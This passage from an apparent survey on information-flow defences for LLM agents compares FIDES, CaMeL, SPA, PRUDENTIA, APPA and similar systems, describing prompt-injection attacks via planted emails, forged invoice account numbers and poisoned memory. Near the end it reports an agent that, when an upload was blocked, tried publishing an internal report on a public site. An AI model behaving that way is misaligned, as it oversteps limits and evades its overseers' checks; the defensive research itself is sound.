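| 14 labels | 91.5% | 7.4% | 8.9% |
| 7 labels, but only 3 pass between agents | 88.7% | 6.3% | 22.8% |

Each larger set of labels stopped more attacks and caused slightly more false positives. An operator has to choose between these four versions according to which error costs more. The last configuration is simply a bad setting, because letting all seven labels pass between agents improved every figure. (These are averages over many tasks, so they don't show whether any particular false block disappeared.)

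### Planner mistakes and wrong labels

Some failures look like limits of the policy but have another cause. The agent may choose a route the policy blocks when a permitted one was available. For example, the messaging agent listed all the channels even though the user had already named one.

A policy rules out a whole workflow only if every workable route contains a blocked step, so a false block of one step doesn't prove that it does. Costa and colleagues also saw GPT-4o confuse the names of hidden values, which delayed or prevented tasks that the policy allowed. On travel tasks, replacing GPT-4o with o1 raised completion from 41% to 68% under the same policy, so the model accounted for much of the earlier shortfall.

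Wrong labels are harder to notice because the policy applies its rules correctly to incorrect information. For example, Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES can list too few permitted readers for an email, because someone may have shared it beyond its original recipients. In one task, the agent couldn't return the right password-reset link to the user because it had no way to tell trusted senders from untrusted ones. Labels based on authenticated sender addresses could let it tell them apart.

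Labels can also mislead because of how they spread. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares FIDES labels with NeuroTaint, a method that tries to trace which data actually influenced a later action. In 140 test cases where nothing had passed from the source to the action, the FIDES labels flagged 94 and NeuroTaint flagged one. But in 14 harmless cases where several sources overlapped in topic, NeuroTaint flagged all 14, while the FIDES labels flagged nine.

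An operator can correct a wrongly assigned label. But if a label is misleading because it spreads to everything in the context, the mechanism has to change so that the software tracks influence differently.

### An order for diagnosis

Before starting, the operator should record the refused step and choose the attack that must stay blocked. Three checks then narrow down the cause, starting with the cheapest:

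1. **Change the settings.** Run both recorded steps through the policy with other settings. If one setting allows the legitimate step and blocks the attack, this is a tuning failure.
2. **Supply the missing information.** Correct the labels by hand and fill in any missing records. If the existing rules then decide correctly, the policy had bad input. If someone also has to write a new kind of condition, the design lacked a feature or a way to use it.
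3. **Replace the planner with a known good plan.** Run a sequence of calls that a person knows will complete the task, and leave the policy unchanged. If the policy allows the sequence, the agent took a bad route.

SafeFlow provides a typical case for the second check. It blocks an agent from sending sensitive data, even when the task legitimately requires it, if the record of the user's authorisation is missing. Adding the record releases the action without any change to the rules. Missing information can also hide an attack. If the log doesn't connect a sensitive read to a later send, SafeFlow treats them as two harmless events. Dai and colleagues call this "an observability failure, not a rule failure".

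The first check needs no new model runs, but it can exaggerate the damage. NOMOS requires the user to confirm every change to a booking separately. When Yu and colleagues replayed old runs, this rule would have refused five of the six new bookings in runs that had completed their tasks, mostly because the agent had made several changes after one confirmation. In live runs, the agent could ask the user again after a refusal, and it completed 47.6% of the airline tasks with the rules and 39.2% without them.

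If all three checks fail, the policy's design is the likely cause. Comparing the features of both steps can prove that no good setting exists, because no setting will separate steps whose features are the same. Trying settings one by one can't prove this, since the operator may have missed a good one.

### Why exceptions don't remove the limit

An operator can't always rescue a workflow by adding an exception. For example, the session rule refuses the invoice payment. An exception for payments made after reading the inbox uses only features the rule already has, but it allows the attacker's payment as well as the genuine one. An exception for payments to known accounts separates the two, but the policy then has to record where each account number came from. This makes it a payee-provenance rule for payments, and it will refuse payments to new suppliers.

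(An exception can also succeed with the existing features if they already differ between the two steps. In that case the false block was a tuning failure to begin with.)

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) shows both a design limit and a way around it. In one test, the policy filtered requests for privileged actions by the label on their source. This cut attack success from 18.5% to zero, but it also blocked every benign privileged request that came from a user or a tool. A later test added a permission token, which the software issues before it calls the model. For example, a token might allow deletions only in one temporary folder, and the software checks the file path in the agent's call against that token. The policy can then allow a deletion that the owner has approved, because the token provides information that the source label didn't.

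NOMOS shows what can happen when a change adds no such fact. One version of its Slack rules checked a message's "recipient", but some Slack tools have no argument with that name, so the rule never applied to them. Attackers' calls went through in 15 of 105 attacked runs. Yu and colleagues then switched to a broader condition that required every target to come from the user. This stopped all the attacks, but completion of benign tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. Many legitimate Slack tasks involve people or addresses that the agent finds by reading messages, and the attacker's targets also appear in those messages.

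Exceptions for individual cases are a more serious challenge. An operator can add a new supplier's account number to the list of known payees, and the policy will then allow the payment. But someone has to check each new supplier's account first, and that check provides the information the policy lacked. The test therefore applies to a type of workflow, such as paying a new supplier's first invoice, and the operator has to choose the settings before the agent reads the invoice. Otherwise, an operator could call any failure a tuning failure by approving that case afterwards.

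*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same problem for labels as "label creep", in which cautious propagation spreads labels so far that the agent becomes unusable unless developers find safe, automatic rules for relaxing them. Such a rule needs evidence that the data is safe to release or act on, which the label alone doesn't provide.

Designers of older software faced this choice too. Naumann and coauthors describe how history-based access control, used for systems such as Java and .NET, can stop authorised code from performing a sensitive operation because less trusted code ran earlier. They proposed information-based access control instead.

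## Designs that keep fetched content away from the model that plans

A session rule blocks the invoice payment because the invoice email has entered the planning model's context. An operator can keep that rule but have the agent's software store each fetched result in a variable and give the model only the variable's name. The model can then send the result to another tool without reading it, so text planted in the result can't influence which tool it calls.

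This allows some workflows that a session rule blocks. It helps less when the fetched content has to determine who gets paid or what the agent does next.

### Passing a result along unread

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed an early design with two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the design assumes that an attacker may take it over at any time. A controller, which is ordinary software, stores results, runs tools and shows text to the user. The privileged model never receives free text from the quarantined one, but it may receive a category from a fixed set, because the controller can check that the category is in the set.

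FIDES, the design by Costa and colleagues, builds on this pattern. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the three latest emails, sent to a named person on Slack:

1. The planning model calls read_emails(number=3). The software stores the emails and returns only a name, #read_emails_0.
2. The model calls query_llm with an instruction to summarise #read_emails_0. The quarantined model reads the emails and writes a summary, which the software stores as #query_llm_0.
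3. The model calls send_message with the person's name and #query_llm_0. The software replaces the variable with the summary just before it runs the call.

In the basic agent, the call and all its arguments take the label of the whole context. With variables, each part can have its own label:

| | Decision to send | Recipient | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planning model reads the emails | Untrusted | Untrusted | Untrusted |
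| The emails stay in variables | Trusted | Trusted | Untrusted |

A policy can now require a trusted decision and a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted message.

Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that leaks text to the privileged model removes the protection. An attacker can also write text that, when the controller displays it, persuades the user to do something harmful.

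Another gap in the two-model pattern is that it protects the choice of actions but not the data those actions use, as Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) point out in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*. If the quarantined model reads a forged invoice, it may return the attacker's account number. The privileged model then makes the payment it planned, but to the wrong account.

### Writing the whole plan first

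CaMeL, which Google DeepMind described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), addresses this gap. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads anything. For the invoice task, a simplified program might be:

```
emails  = read_inbox()
account = quarantined_model("Find the account number", emails)
amount  = quarantined_model("Find the amount due", emails)
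send_money(account, amount)
```

A planted instruction to change the user's password has no effect because the program contains no call that changes passwords. But a forged account number could still end up in the variable `account`. CaMeL therefore attaches to each value a record of its sources and who may receive it, and checks this record against the tool's policy before calling the tool.

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, note that these policies can express finer conditions than a simple label comparison, but safety then depends on someone writing each tool's policy correctly. If the policy for send_money requires a payee from a trusted source, it blocks payment of a genuine invoice as well as a forged one.

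A program written in advance can include branches, such as "if the hotel has a room, book it", but the planner has to foresee them. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which applies the method to agents that operate a computer's screen, identifies dependence on unseen data as the main limit. When a task doesn't describe the starting situation, the number of branches grows exponentially. For example, three possible outcomes at each of five steps make 243 paths. Better prompts, with more checks on the state of the screen, helped the planner cover more cases.

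### Reading only part of the content

In FIDES, the planning model chooses one tool call at a time, so it doesn't need a complete plan at the start. The software hides only the data that would make the context's label more restrictive. If an email's date is trusted but its body is not, the model receives the date and a variable name in place of the body.

When the model needs hidden content to choose its next step, it can inspect the variable, which puts the full text into its context. The context then takes on the text's label, and the policy restricts later calls just as a session rule would.

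The other option is to ask the quarantined model a question and limit the form of the answer. FIDES orders these forms by how much information they can carry:

bool ⊑ enum ⊑ string

A bool is a yes or no, an enum is a choice from a fixed list, and a string is free text. Each answer's label includes its type, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no but refuse untrusted free text.

In one example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of a hotel's reviews, and for a reservation if the hotel's rating is above 4. The quarantined model writes the summary and checks whether the rating is above 4. The summary stays in a variable until the software shows it to the user. The planning model reads only the result of the rating check, "true", and books the hotel for the dates in the user's request.

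An attacker who controls a review could spoil the summary and perhaps change the answer, but couldn't make the agent send an email. Still, Seip and colleagues argue that a single bit can do harm, because it can send the planner down the branch the attacker wants. Several answers give the attacker more control, because k yes-or-no questions have up to 2^k combinations of answers.

Limiting the format of an answer also does little to stop an attacker from changing the payee, because a forged account number has the same format as a genuine one and passes the same check. Seip and colleagues built attacks in which the injected value has the same type as the value the task needs.

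### The four kinds of workflow

Hiding content helps most when it affects little of the later call:

| What the fetched content decides | What the agent can now do | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the note about a room booking) | Write the note without having seen the salaries | Nothing to the note |
| The payload (the project summary) | Send a summary that the planning model hasn't read | Spoil the summary |
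| An argument (the invoice) | Pay an account held in a variable, if the policy accepts an untrusted payee | Replace the account number |
| The choice of action (the to-do list) | Choose among actions listed in advance | Trigger any action on that list |

For the room-booking note, the system must hide confidential data as well as untrusted data. Costa and colleagues hid only untrusted data in their tests, so a trusted salary file would still have entered the context.

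The decision to send the project summary now stays trusted even if an email is untrusted. This satisfies the email policy in FIDES, so the agent can brief a manager who wasn't copied on one of the emails.

The outcome for the invoice depends on how the policy treats a tool call's arguments. In the FIDES tests, the policy for send_money checked the label on the call but ignored the labels on its arguments. It would allow a payment to an account number held in a variable, whether the number was genuine or forged. No attack succeeded in those tests, but the attacks planted instructions for extra tool calls, so the results are little evidence about an attacker who only changes the number on an invoice.

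The to-do list remains the hardest case. The planning model can offer the quarantined model a fixed set of actions, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding an email. This works for items that match one of these actions. If the to-do list includes renewing a parking permit, no action matches, and the planning model has to read the item to determine what to do. An attacker's item can then influence the planning model just as a genuine one can. A larger set of actions would cover more genuine items but also give the attacker more to choose from.

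Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, classify such tasks as "Replan-Needed" and don't support them. They cite an earlier analysis that found no such tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites. By contrast, many of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks are data dependent, so how much hiding content limits an agent varies greatly with the tasks in the benchmark.

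### What FIDES gained and what it cost

Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with the basic agent under the same policy and without attacks. The table shows the change in the share of tasks completed when FIDES replaced the basic agent, in percentage points:

| Tasks | With GPT-4o | With o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | +22.0 | +16.5 |
| Travel | −32.0 | −7.0 |
| Banking | +15.0 | +18.7 |
| Slack messaging | +27.6 | +37.2 |
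| Average of the four | +8 | +16 |

Costa and colleagues report averages of 8% and 16% more tasks. The travel result lowers both, because the policy hardly restricted the basic agent there, while FIDES still had to work with variables.

The effect of that extra work is easier to see with the policy checks off. FIDES completed 23.7 percentage points fewer tasks than the basic agent when both used GPT-4o, but only 6.3 points fewer when both used o1. GPT-4o could use the quarantined model correctly but didn't do so consistently. Each question to the quarantined model also adds a turn, which takes time and tokens.

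Under the policy, the simpler planner, which can't read variables at all, completed an average of 46% of tasks with GPT-4o and 20% with o1. The rate probably dropped because o1 guesses less at hidden data. On travel tasks, it fell from 44% to 4%.

Storing fetched content in variables doesn't replace the policy. With the policy checks off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES because the planning model could still open a variable and follow the instructions inside. None succeeded against the simpler planner, which couldn't open variables.

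### Where SPA rejected its plans

SPA, the system by Girrens and Wang, combines a plan written in advance with strict flow checks. The planning model writes the plan once, using six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, query the quarantined model, display something, branch, and loop. SPA checks the whole plan before running any of it.

In the notation used for labels earlier, a step that uses the inputs x₁ to xₖ has the label

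label(step) = label(conditions) ⊔ label(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₖ)

The conditions determine whether the step runs. SPA rejects the plan if any tool call has a more restrictive label than the tool accepts.

This rule closes a gap in FIDES, whose guarantee doesn't cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of calls, but it also blocks much legitimate work. If send_email accepts only trusted input, an untrusted summary makes SPA reject the email, even when the recipient came from the user. The operator could let send_email accept untrusted input, but SPA would then accept an untrusted recipient too.

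The invoice payment fails for a similar reason. Suppose the plan takes the payee from the bank's records and pays only if the account on the invoice matches one in those records. The payee may be trusted, but the decision to pay depends on the invoice, so the payment inherits the invoice's untrusted label. A rule that checked only the payee's provenance would allow the same payment.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo with GPT-5.4-nano:

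| | Flow checks off | Flow checks on |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate tasks completed without an attack | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| Runs that reached execution | About 81% | About 37% |
| Runs rejected by the flow checks | None | About 53% |
| Successful attacks | 4 of 949 | 0 of 949 |

The completion rates give more weight to areas with more attack runs. If each of the 97 tasks counts once, SPA completed 51 with the checks off and 27 with them on. The net loss was 10 of 40 office tasks, 7 of 20 travel tasks, 6 of 21 Slack tasks and 1 of 16 banking tasks.

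Most rejected plans passed a tool's untrusted output to another tool that required more trusted input. The planning model wrote these plans before the agent read any current data, so the planted text couldn't have caused the rejections. Some of the rejected plans would have failed anyway, so not every rejection stopped the agent from completing a task.

The four attacks that the checks stopped all occurred in one banking task. The quarantined model read planted text, and its output reached tools that should have received only trusted input. Without the checks, three runs sent money to the attacker and one changed the password. Fixing the plan in advance had already prevented nearly all the other attacks, so the checks' added protection on this benchmark seems small relative to their drawbacks. They would matter more against attackers who replace values without adding instructions.

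SPA also gives the planner only one attempt. If the checks reject a plan, the task ends, and the model gets no explanation. Girrens and Wang chose this so that a model couldn't keep revising an unsafe plan until it passed. But it also means SPA can't switch to an allowed plan when one exists, so the 24-point loss may be larger than the flow rule alone would cause.

Girrens and Wang also tried hiding the descriptions of the installed tools from the planner, in case an attacker had written one. The planner invented the tools it needed, and the software tried to match them to real ones. The matching failed in about three quarters of runs, and the agent completed only 14.1% of tasks even with the flow checks off.

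### Keeping stored results hidden between requests

An agent with memory can later bring untrusted content back to the planner. In Girrens and Wang's example, a user asks on Monday for the details of an invoice from Acme, and on Tuesday asks the agent to pay it. SPA stores the invoice with its original label. On Tuesday, the planner receives a description of the stored data, its format and the request that produced it, but not the data itself. The plan can retrieve the invoice, which the flow checks still treat as untrusted.

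To test this, they split each AgentDojo task into two to five requests. When a suitable stored result was available, later plans retrieved one in 95.4% of cases with the flow checks off and 89.9% with them on. The planner therefore seldom needed to see the data to find the right item.

The checks still cut completion from 62.5% to 35.3%. With the checks off, showing the stored values to the planner raised completion only from 62.5% to 65.9%, while successful attacks rose from 0.3% to 0.6%. Girrens and Wang caution that AgentDojo's attacks weren't designed to lie dormant in memory, so this is a weak test of that danger.

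### Fixing the plan without restricting the data

Baya, a web agent by Chow and colleagues, shows that planning in advance doesn't have to mean completing fewer tasks. A coding model writes a Python program before the agent visits the live site, and only the program handles the site's content. Baya completed 77.8% of 581 WebArena tasks, compared with 66.7% for an ordinary agent with the same documented website functions and 55.1% for one that could only use the browser. In a separate security test, no attack succeeded against Baya, while 16.2% and 25.5% succeeded against the other two, respectively.

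However, Baya doesn't check whether a value is trustworthy, so a dishonest seller might still trick it into buying a counterfeit. The purchase is part of the plan, and only the product is wrong. The results suggest that much of SPA's loss comes from its restrictions on data, though the two systems used different models and tasks.

The approach also needs preparation, because the developers had to write trusted functions for each website by hand. One forum offered only 16 functions of its own, enough for a third of its tasks, so they had to automate the rest through the browser. Baya was also slower, averaging 327 seconds per task, compared with 87 seconds for the ordinary agent with the same functions.

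When a model writes a program without seeing the site, the program often contains mistakes. For example, the documentation may list a quantity as optional when the site requires it. Baya lets the model revise the program up to three times, but shows it only error messages from trusted code, such as "quantity is required". The messages can't include product descriptions, usernames or other site content, since an attacker could use those to influence the model.

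### Handles and sealed reads

The handles in Liu's experiment work much like variables, but the runtime also records who may use each one and for how long. The agent can have the runtime move data directly from a handle to a destination, an operation called a pipe. The runtime checks that the caller owns the handle and may write to the destination, that the handle is still valid, and that the destination accepts this category of data.

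Pipes alone leave a way around these checks. If the agent may also read the full text, it can copy the text into an ordinary argument, which carries no label. A sealed read prevents this by returning a handle that the agent can pipe but not open. Liu tested sealed reads with a classified note:

| What the agent tries to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Pipe the note to a destination that accepts personal data | Allowed |
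| Pipe the note to a destination that doesn't accept it | Refused |
| Open the note to forward its text | Refused |
| Open the note because the user legitimately asked to see it | Refused |
| Put the handle's name in an ordinary argument | Only the name is written |
| Send the same text after learning it elsewhere | Allowed |

The system refuses the user's legitimate request because it checks only whether the agent is trying to open a sealed handle, not why. Both attempts to open the note have the same features, so the check can't distinguish them, which makes this a mechanism failure.

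A system can hide data from the model and still show it to the user. Willison's controller can show the user a hidden summary without giving it to the privileged model. SPA likewise treats the user's screen as a destination with its own rules, and replaces only the parts the user may not see. A handle system could add a similar destination to show the user the note while keeping it from the agent.

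### Separate agents for sensitive tools

An operator can also separate data by dividing the work among several agents. If one agent reads the salary file and another books rooms, the booking agent's context contains no salary data unless the first agent passes some on.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this without using a language model. They generated random tasks, mostly with 20 tool calls, and spread the calls among agents that keep what they have seen. Some calls introduced a sensitive label, which then passed to every agent that received or relayed the data. They measured

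loss = calls that introduce or run under a sensitive label / all calls

This is only a stand-in for lost work, because a policy may allow many calls that involve sensitive data.

The arrangement of the agents affected how far labels spread. When every agent could contact every other directly, labels spread no further than in the ideal arrangement for each task. With five agents and four sensitive calls, the loss was higher than in the ideal arrangement by about 3 percentage points in a ring, 4 in a hierarchy and 5 in a star, where a central agent relays messages. An agent that relays a message picks up its label and can pass it on with later messages.

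Increasing the number of agents from 5 to 20 reduced the loss, because each agent's context held less of the task. But if every agent can contact every other, the operator has to monitor 190 connections instead of 10. Random networks with fewer connections achieved nearly the same result.

Grouping the sensitive tools in particular agents reduced the loss in every arrangement compared with scattering them at random. A company could, for example, give one agent all the tools that read financial records. The improvement was smaller in arrangements that relied on relays, because the data still passed through other agents.

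No arrangement removed the loss entirely, because some calls need the sensitive data itself. Separate agents can protect the room-booking note but not the invoice, because the agent that pays the invoice needs the account number that another agent found in the email.

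## Approval, endorsement and recovery after a refusal

SPA stops when a call is refused, but other systems ask a person to approve the call, ask a person to vouch for the data behind it, or let the agent look for another way to do the task that the policy permits. In the invoice task, the user could approve the one payment, or confirm that the invoice email is genuine so that the agent can act on it freely. The agent might also find the supplier's account in the company's records and pay that account instead.

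The harm from a false block depends largely on what happens next. A refused payment is a small nuisance if the user can answer a question in a few seconds, but a serious fault if the agent is running overnight with nobody to ask.

### Approving a call or endorsing the data

An approval covers one call and leaves all labels unchanged, so if the agent's context is untrusted, its next consequential action needs another approval. With an endorsement, the user declares that an untrusted text is safe to act on. The software then relabels the text as trusted, and the agent can read it without restricting its later calls.

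Kolluri and colleagues illustrate the difference with a harmless email from an untrusted source that contains a to-do list of ten items, each requiring a consequential action. If the agent reads the email without an endorsement, the user has to approve ten calls, whereas endorsing the email once covers all ten.

Endorsing the list also permits more than approving a single call does. Suppose an attacker has added an eleventh item that forwards the user's mailbox. A user who approves each call sees the forwarding request on its own, while one who endorses the list has to spot the item when reading the email. If they miss it, the policy will let the agent forward the mailbox. Endorsement helps even less with an invoice, because a forged account number looks just like a genuine one.

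The equivalent for secret data is declassification, which loosens a confidentiality label. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to offer it. Whether the agent may share private information depends heavily on the situation, so they ask the user to approve the particular call instead.

### A planner that knows the policy

Kolluri and colleagues built endorsement into PRUDENTIA, an agent based on FIDES. FIDES keeps untrusted text in variables, but its planning model doesn't know the policies. It may open a variable needlessly and then find that it can no longer act. PRUDENTIA uses the same enforcement but tells the model more:

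- Each tool's description states the policy on that tool, and the model keeps track of its own context's label.
- Before it opens a variable, the model calls a planning tool, explains why it needs the text and lists the calls it intends to make afterwards.
- When it opens the variable, the model chooses whether to ask the user for an endorsement.

An unnecessary endorsement wastes the user's time, so the model should ask for one only if it plans to take a consequential action afterwards. In one AgentDojo task, the user wants a summary of a day's appointments and a password-reset link from an email. The model planned no consequential actions, so it opened the appointment descriptions without an endorsement. This made its context untrusted, but it could still search the mailbox and show the link, so it finished without interrupting the user.

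The model's choices affect how often the agent interrupts the user, but they can't let a call bypass the policy. If the model wrongly skips an endorsement, the software still requires approval for the next consequential action.

### Counting interventions

Let v(τ) be the number of times a run τ needs a person. Kolluri and colleagues define two measures for a set of n tasks:

HITL load = Σ v(τᵢ), taken over the completed tasks

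TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v(τᵢ) ≤ k) / n

HITL stands for "human in the loop" and TCR for "task completion rate". TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent completes by itself, and TCR@∞ is the share it completes with unlimited approvals.

Here is a made-up set of five tasks:

| Task | Completed? | Interventions with approvals only | Interventions with endorsement available |
|---|---|---|---|
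| Send the note about the room booking | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Send the project summary | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Pay the invoice | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Carry out the ten-item to-do list | Yes | 10 | 1 |
| Rebook a trip | No | 4 | 4 |

With approvals only:

HITL load = 0 + 0 + 1 + 10 = 11

TCR@0 = 2/5 = 40%  TCR@1 = 3/5 = 60%  TCR@10 = 4/5 = 80%

With endorsement available:

HITL load = 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 2

TCR@0 = 2/5 = 40%  TCR@1 = 4/5 = 80%

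TCR@∞ is 80% in both cases, because no number of approvals would make the failed trip succeed. The load leaves out the four interventions on that trip. Kolluri and colleagues reason that a person would have rejected some of those calls or stopped the run, but the person would still have spent time on them. An agent can also lower its load by completing fewer tasks, so the load means little without the completion rate.

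Both measures come from runs without attacks. No real users took part, and the calculation assumes that a person would approve every call in a completed run.

### An uneven comparison

Kolluri and colleagues object to how researchers usually report the performance lost to a strict policy. The defended agent has to work without approvals, so its score is TCR@0. The undefended agent never needs approval, so its score is effectively TCR@∞. The gap between the two scores therefore combines the effect of the policy with the effect of having nobody available to approve actions.

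Their own baseline is an agent that needs approval before every consequential action. (GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code similarly asks before any tool call that does more than read.) With o3-mini as the model, the results on AgentDojo were:

| When the agent needs approval | TCR@0 | TCR@∞ |
|---|---|---|
| Before every consequential action | 24.3% | 62.5% |
| Only when an information-flow policy refuses the call | 35.5% | 62.5% |

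The usual comparison, 35.5% against 62.5%, shows a loss of 27 percentage points. The policy produces a gain of 11.2 points when neither agent can ask anyone, and makes no difference when both can ask freely.

The objection applies to several results in earlier sections, such as the fall from 98.8% to 37.5% that Costa and colleagues measured in banking. That fall is an accurate measure of the loss for an operator who would otherwise let the agent pay bills unattended, but it exaggerates the loss for one who would require approval for every payment anyway. Neither baseline represents an operator who uses an automated judge, such as Claude Code's auto mode.

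### Results on AgentDojo and WASP

On AgentDojo, Kolluri and colleagues ran each agent five times under the same policies. The table gives the averages:

| Model | Agent | TCR@0 | TCR@1 | TCR@∞ | HITL load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Approval before every consequential action | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| GPT-5 | FIDES | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| GPT-5 | PRUDENTIA | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 7.3 |
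| o4-mini | FIDES | 53.2% | 68.5% | 75.7% | 36.8 |
| o4-mini | PRUDENTIA | 59.4% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 19.2 |
| o3-mini | FIDES | 50.1% | 60.8% | 64.3% | 18.8 |
| o3-mini | PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | 66.1% | 69.8% | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | FIDES | 50.3% | 54.6% | 56.3% | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o | PRUDENTIA | 42.5% | 58.4% | 61.4% | 23.8 |

With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA completed about as many tasks as FIDES with less than a fifth of the interventions. It needed about one intervention for every ten tasks it completed. With GPT-4o, the oldest model, it needed three times as many interventions as FIDES and completed fewer tasks unattended. Telling the planner about the policy evidently helps only if the model can use the information.

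The extra planning also costs money. With GPT-4o, an average banking task cost 3.9 cents, compared with 1.5 cents for FIDES and 0.4 cents for a basic agent under the same policy. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce the cost.

WASP tests web agents on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. The user asks the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, and an attacker has planted instructions in the site's posts or issues. PRUDENTIA hides everything the site's users wrote and treats the site's own buttons and text boxes as trusted. Across four models, attacks diverted the baseline agent in 14.6–61.1% of cases and never diverted PRUDENTIA. The baseline needed between 1.0 and 3.7 approvals per task on average, because even a click counts as a consequential action, while PRUDENTIA needed none. PRUDENTIA completed at least as many tasks as the baseline in every setting, partly because the planted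 text no longer confused the planner.

However, all of WASP's user tasks are data independent. An agent can upvote a post, for example, without reading it. The absence of interventions is therefore weak evidence that none would be needed when the agent must read something to know what to do, such as an invoice or a to-do list.

### Reading in a separate branch

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that responds to a refused call with a list of ways to proceed. If the call was refused because of the context's label, reading more data cannot help, because it can only make the label more restrictive.

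What can help depends on the reason for the refusal:

| Reason for the refusal | What can clear it |
|---|---|
| The recipient may not read the data, or the context isn't trusted enough | A ruling on this call, or an approved change to the data, such as redaction |
| A required earlier step is missing | Completing that step |
| The action may happen only once and has already happened | A ruling, if the operator has provided for exceptions |
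| The call would restrict the rest of the session | Accepting the restriction, or making the call in a branch |

A ruling works like an approval, but it can come from a person, a fixed rule or another model. It applies once, to the exact call under review, and does not change any labels.

A branch is a temporary copy of the agent's conversation. It starts with the parent's label, so the agent can't use it to shed restrictions it already has. The branch reads the untrusted data and takes on that data's label, while the parent's label stays the same. Before the branch starts, the parent fixes the form of the branch's answer, which can be a yes or no, a number within limits or a choice from a list, but not free text.

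For example, a support agent may need to read a public issue page and then update an internal database. The policy blocks the update if the agent reads the page itself, but if a branch reads it and returns only the ticket number, severity and affected component, the parent agent can still make the update.

As in FIDES, a fixed format doesn't make a branch's answer true, so the operator has to decide whether the parent may treat it as trusted. A branch could return the account number from an invoice, but the payment will still need a ruling unless the operator trusts that number. Discarding a branch doesn't undo anything it did outside the conversation, such as sending an email.

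Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office workflows they wrote to exercise these mechanisms. The agents completed 88%, 89.5% and 90% of runs (200 per model), and none of 600 attacks succeeded. With permissive rules, the agents completed slightly more runs (90–92.5%), but 30–39.5% of attacks succeeded.

Most of the completed work depended on the ways to recover after a refusal. With GPT-5.6 Luna, removing branches cut completion from 88% to 56.5%, and removing the list of remedies cut it to 35%. No attack succeeded in either case, so an operator who looked only at security would see no difference between these versions.

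Two comparison systems based on FIDES completed only 36–46% of Bench-Corp runs, and 26–35% of attacks succeeded. But their policies left out several of the benchmark's rules, such as one that lets a document be released only once, so these results are not a fair test of FIDES in general.

APPA reduced task completion more on AgentThreatBench, an independent set of 24 tasks. It completed 64.2–76.7% of runs, depending on the model and prompt, while undefended agents completed 83–98%. It stopped all 720 attacks. Some of the loss in completion came from scoring, since three tasks required an exact phrase that APPA's fixed-format answers lacked.

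Kravchenko and colleagues left out AgentDojo because its tasks usually end with the action the user wanted, so keeping the session usable after that point brings no benefit. AgentDojo may therefore understate how much legitimate work a session rule stops in longer jobs, and how much of that work a branch can preserve.

### Refusals that point to a permitted route

Sapien tells the agent which check failed. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such feedback matters. Its system records every tool's inputs and outputs as database tables. A proposed call is a new row, and the policy specifies which earlier rows may supply its values.

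In one example, a user wants to buy the same shirt again. The agent opens the user's email to get a checkout code and finds an advertisement that tells it to buy diet pills. The policy requires the product number to come from the order history, so it blocks the purchase of the pills. The agent receives the failed condition, a short explanation and the names of the tables it may use. It then writes a database query that takes the product number from one of those tables, and the software checks the result again.

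Summers and colleagues compared three responses to a violation on AgentDyn, which extends AgentDojo with harder tasks. The model was Qwen3 235B, and the changes are relative to an agent with no defence:

| Response to a violation | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|
| End the task | −36.2 points |
| Say only that the agent violated a policy, and let it retry | −10.5 points |
| Explain the violation and name permitted sources, and let it retry | +6.5 points |

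Attack success fell to roughly zero in all three cases. With the full explanation, the agent completed 61% of the tasks.

On AgentDojo's office tasks, the system raised completion by an average of 12.7 points across five models and cut attack success by 23.7 points. Kimi K2.5 was the exception, as it completed nearly every task without a defence and fewer with one. The policies stopped all attacks on it but also refused some safe actions, which lowered its completion.

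These runs all contained attacks, so the higher completion rates don't show that the policies didn't interfere with legitimate work. An undefended agent that follows a planted instruction may never finish the user's task, so stopping the attack can raise completion even if the policy also causes some false blocks. Stopping attacks could do little to raise Kimi K2.5's completion rate, which probably made its false blocks easier to see.

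The system can also allow payment to an account that appears only on a bill. Using T for the transfer and B for the fetched bill, the condition is

text(B) contains recipient(T)

A language model then checks whether the account number came from planted instructions. This allows a new supplier's first invoice, which the payee-provenance rule refuses. But a forged bill also contains an account number, so the protection depends on the model detecting the forgery.

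An alternative route isn't always welcome. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that an agent's search for another path after a denial can feel like overreach if the user objected to the action's purpose, not just its method. In an incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

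When Claude Code's auto mode refuses a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to bypass the block. According to Anthropic, a false block therefore usually requires only one retry. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts a person, or ends the process if it can't.

### Whether people notice what they approve

Requiring approval may only shift the burden from the policy to the people who review approval requests. They get tired and approve requests without reading them, so a workflow may appear permitted and safe when nobody is really checking it.

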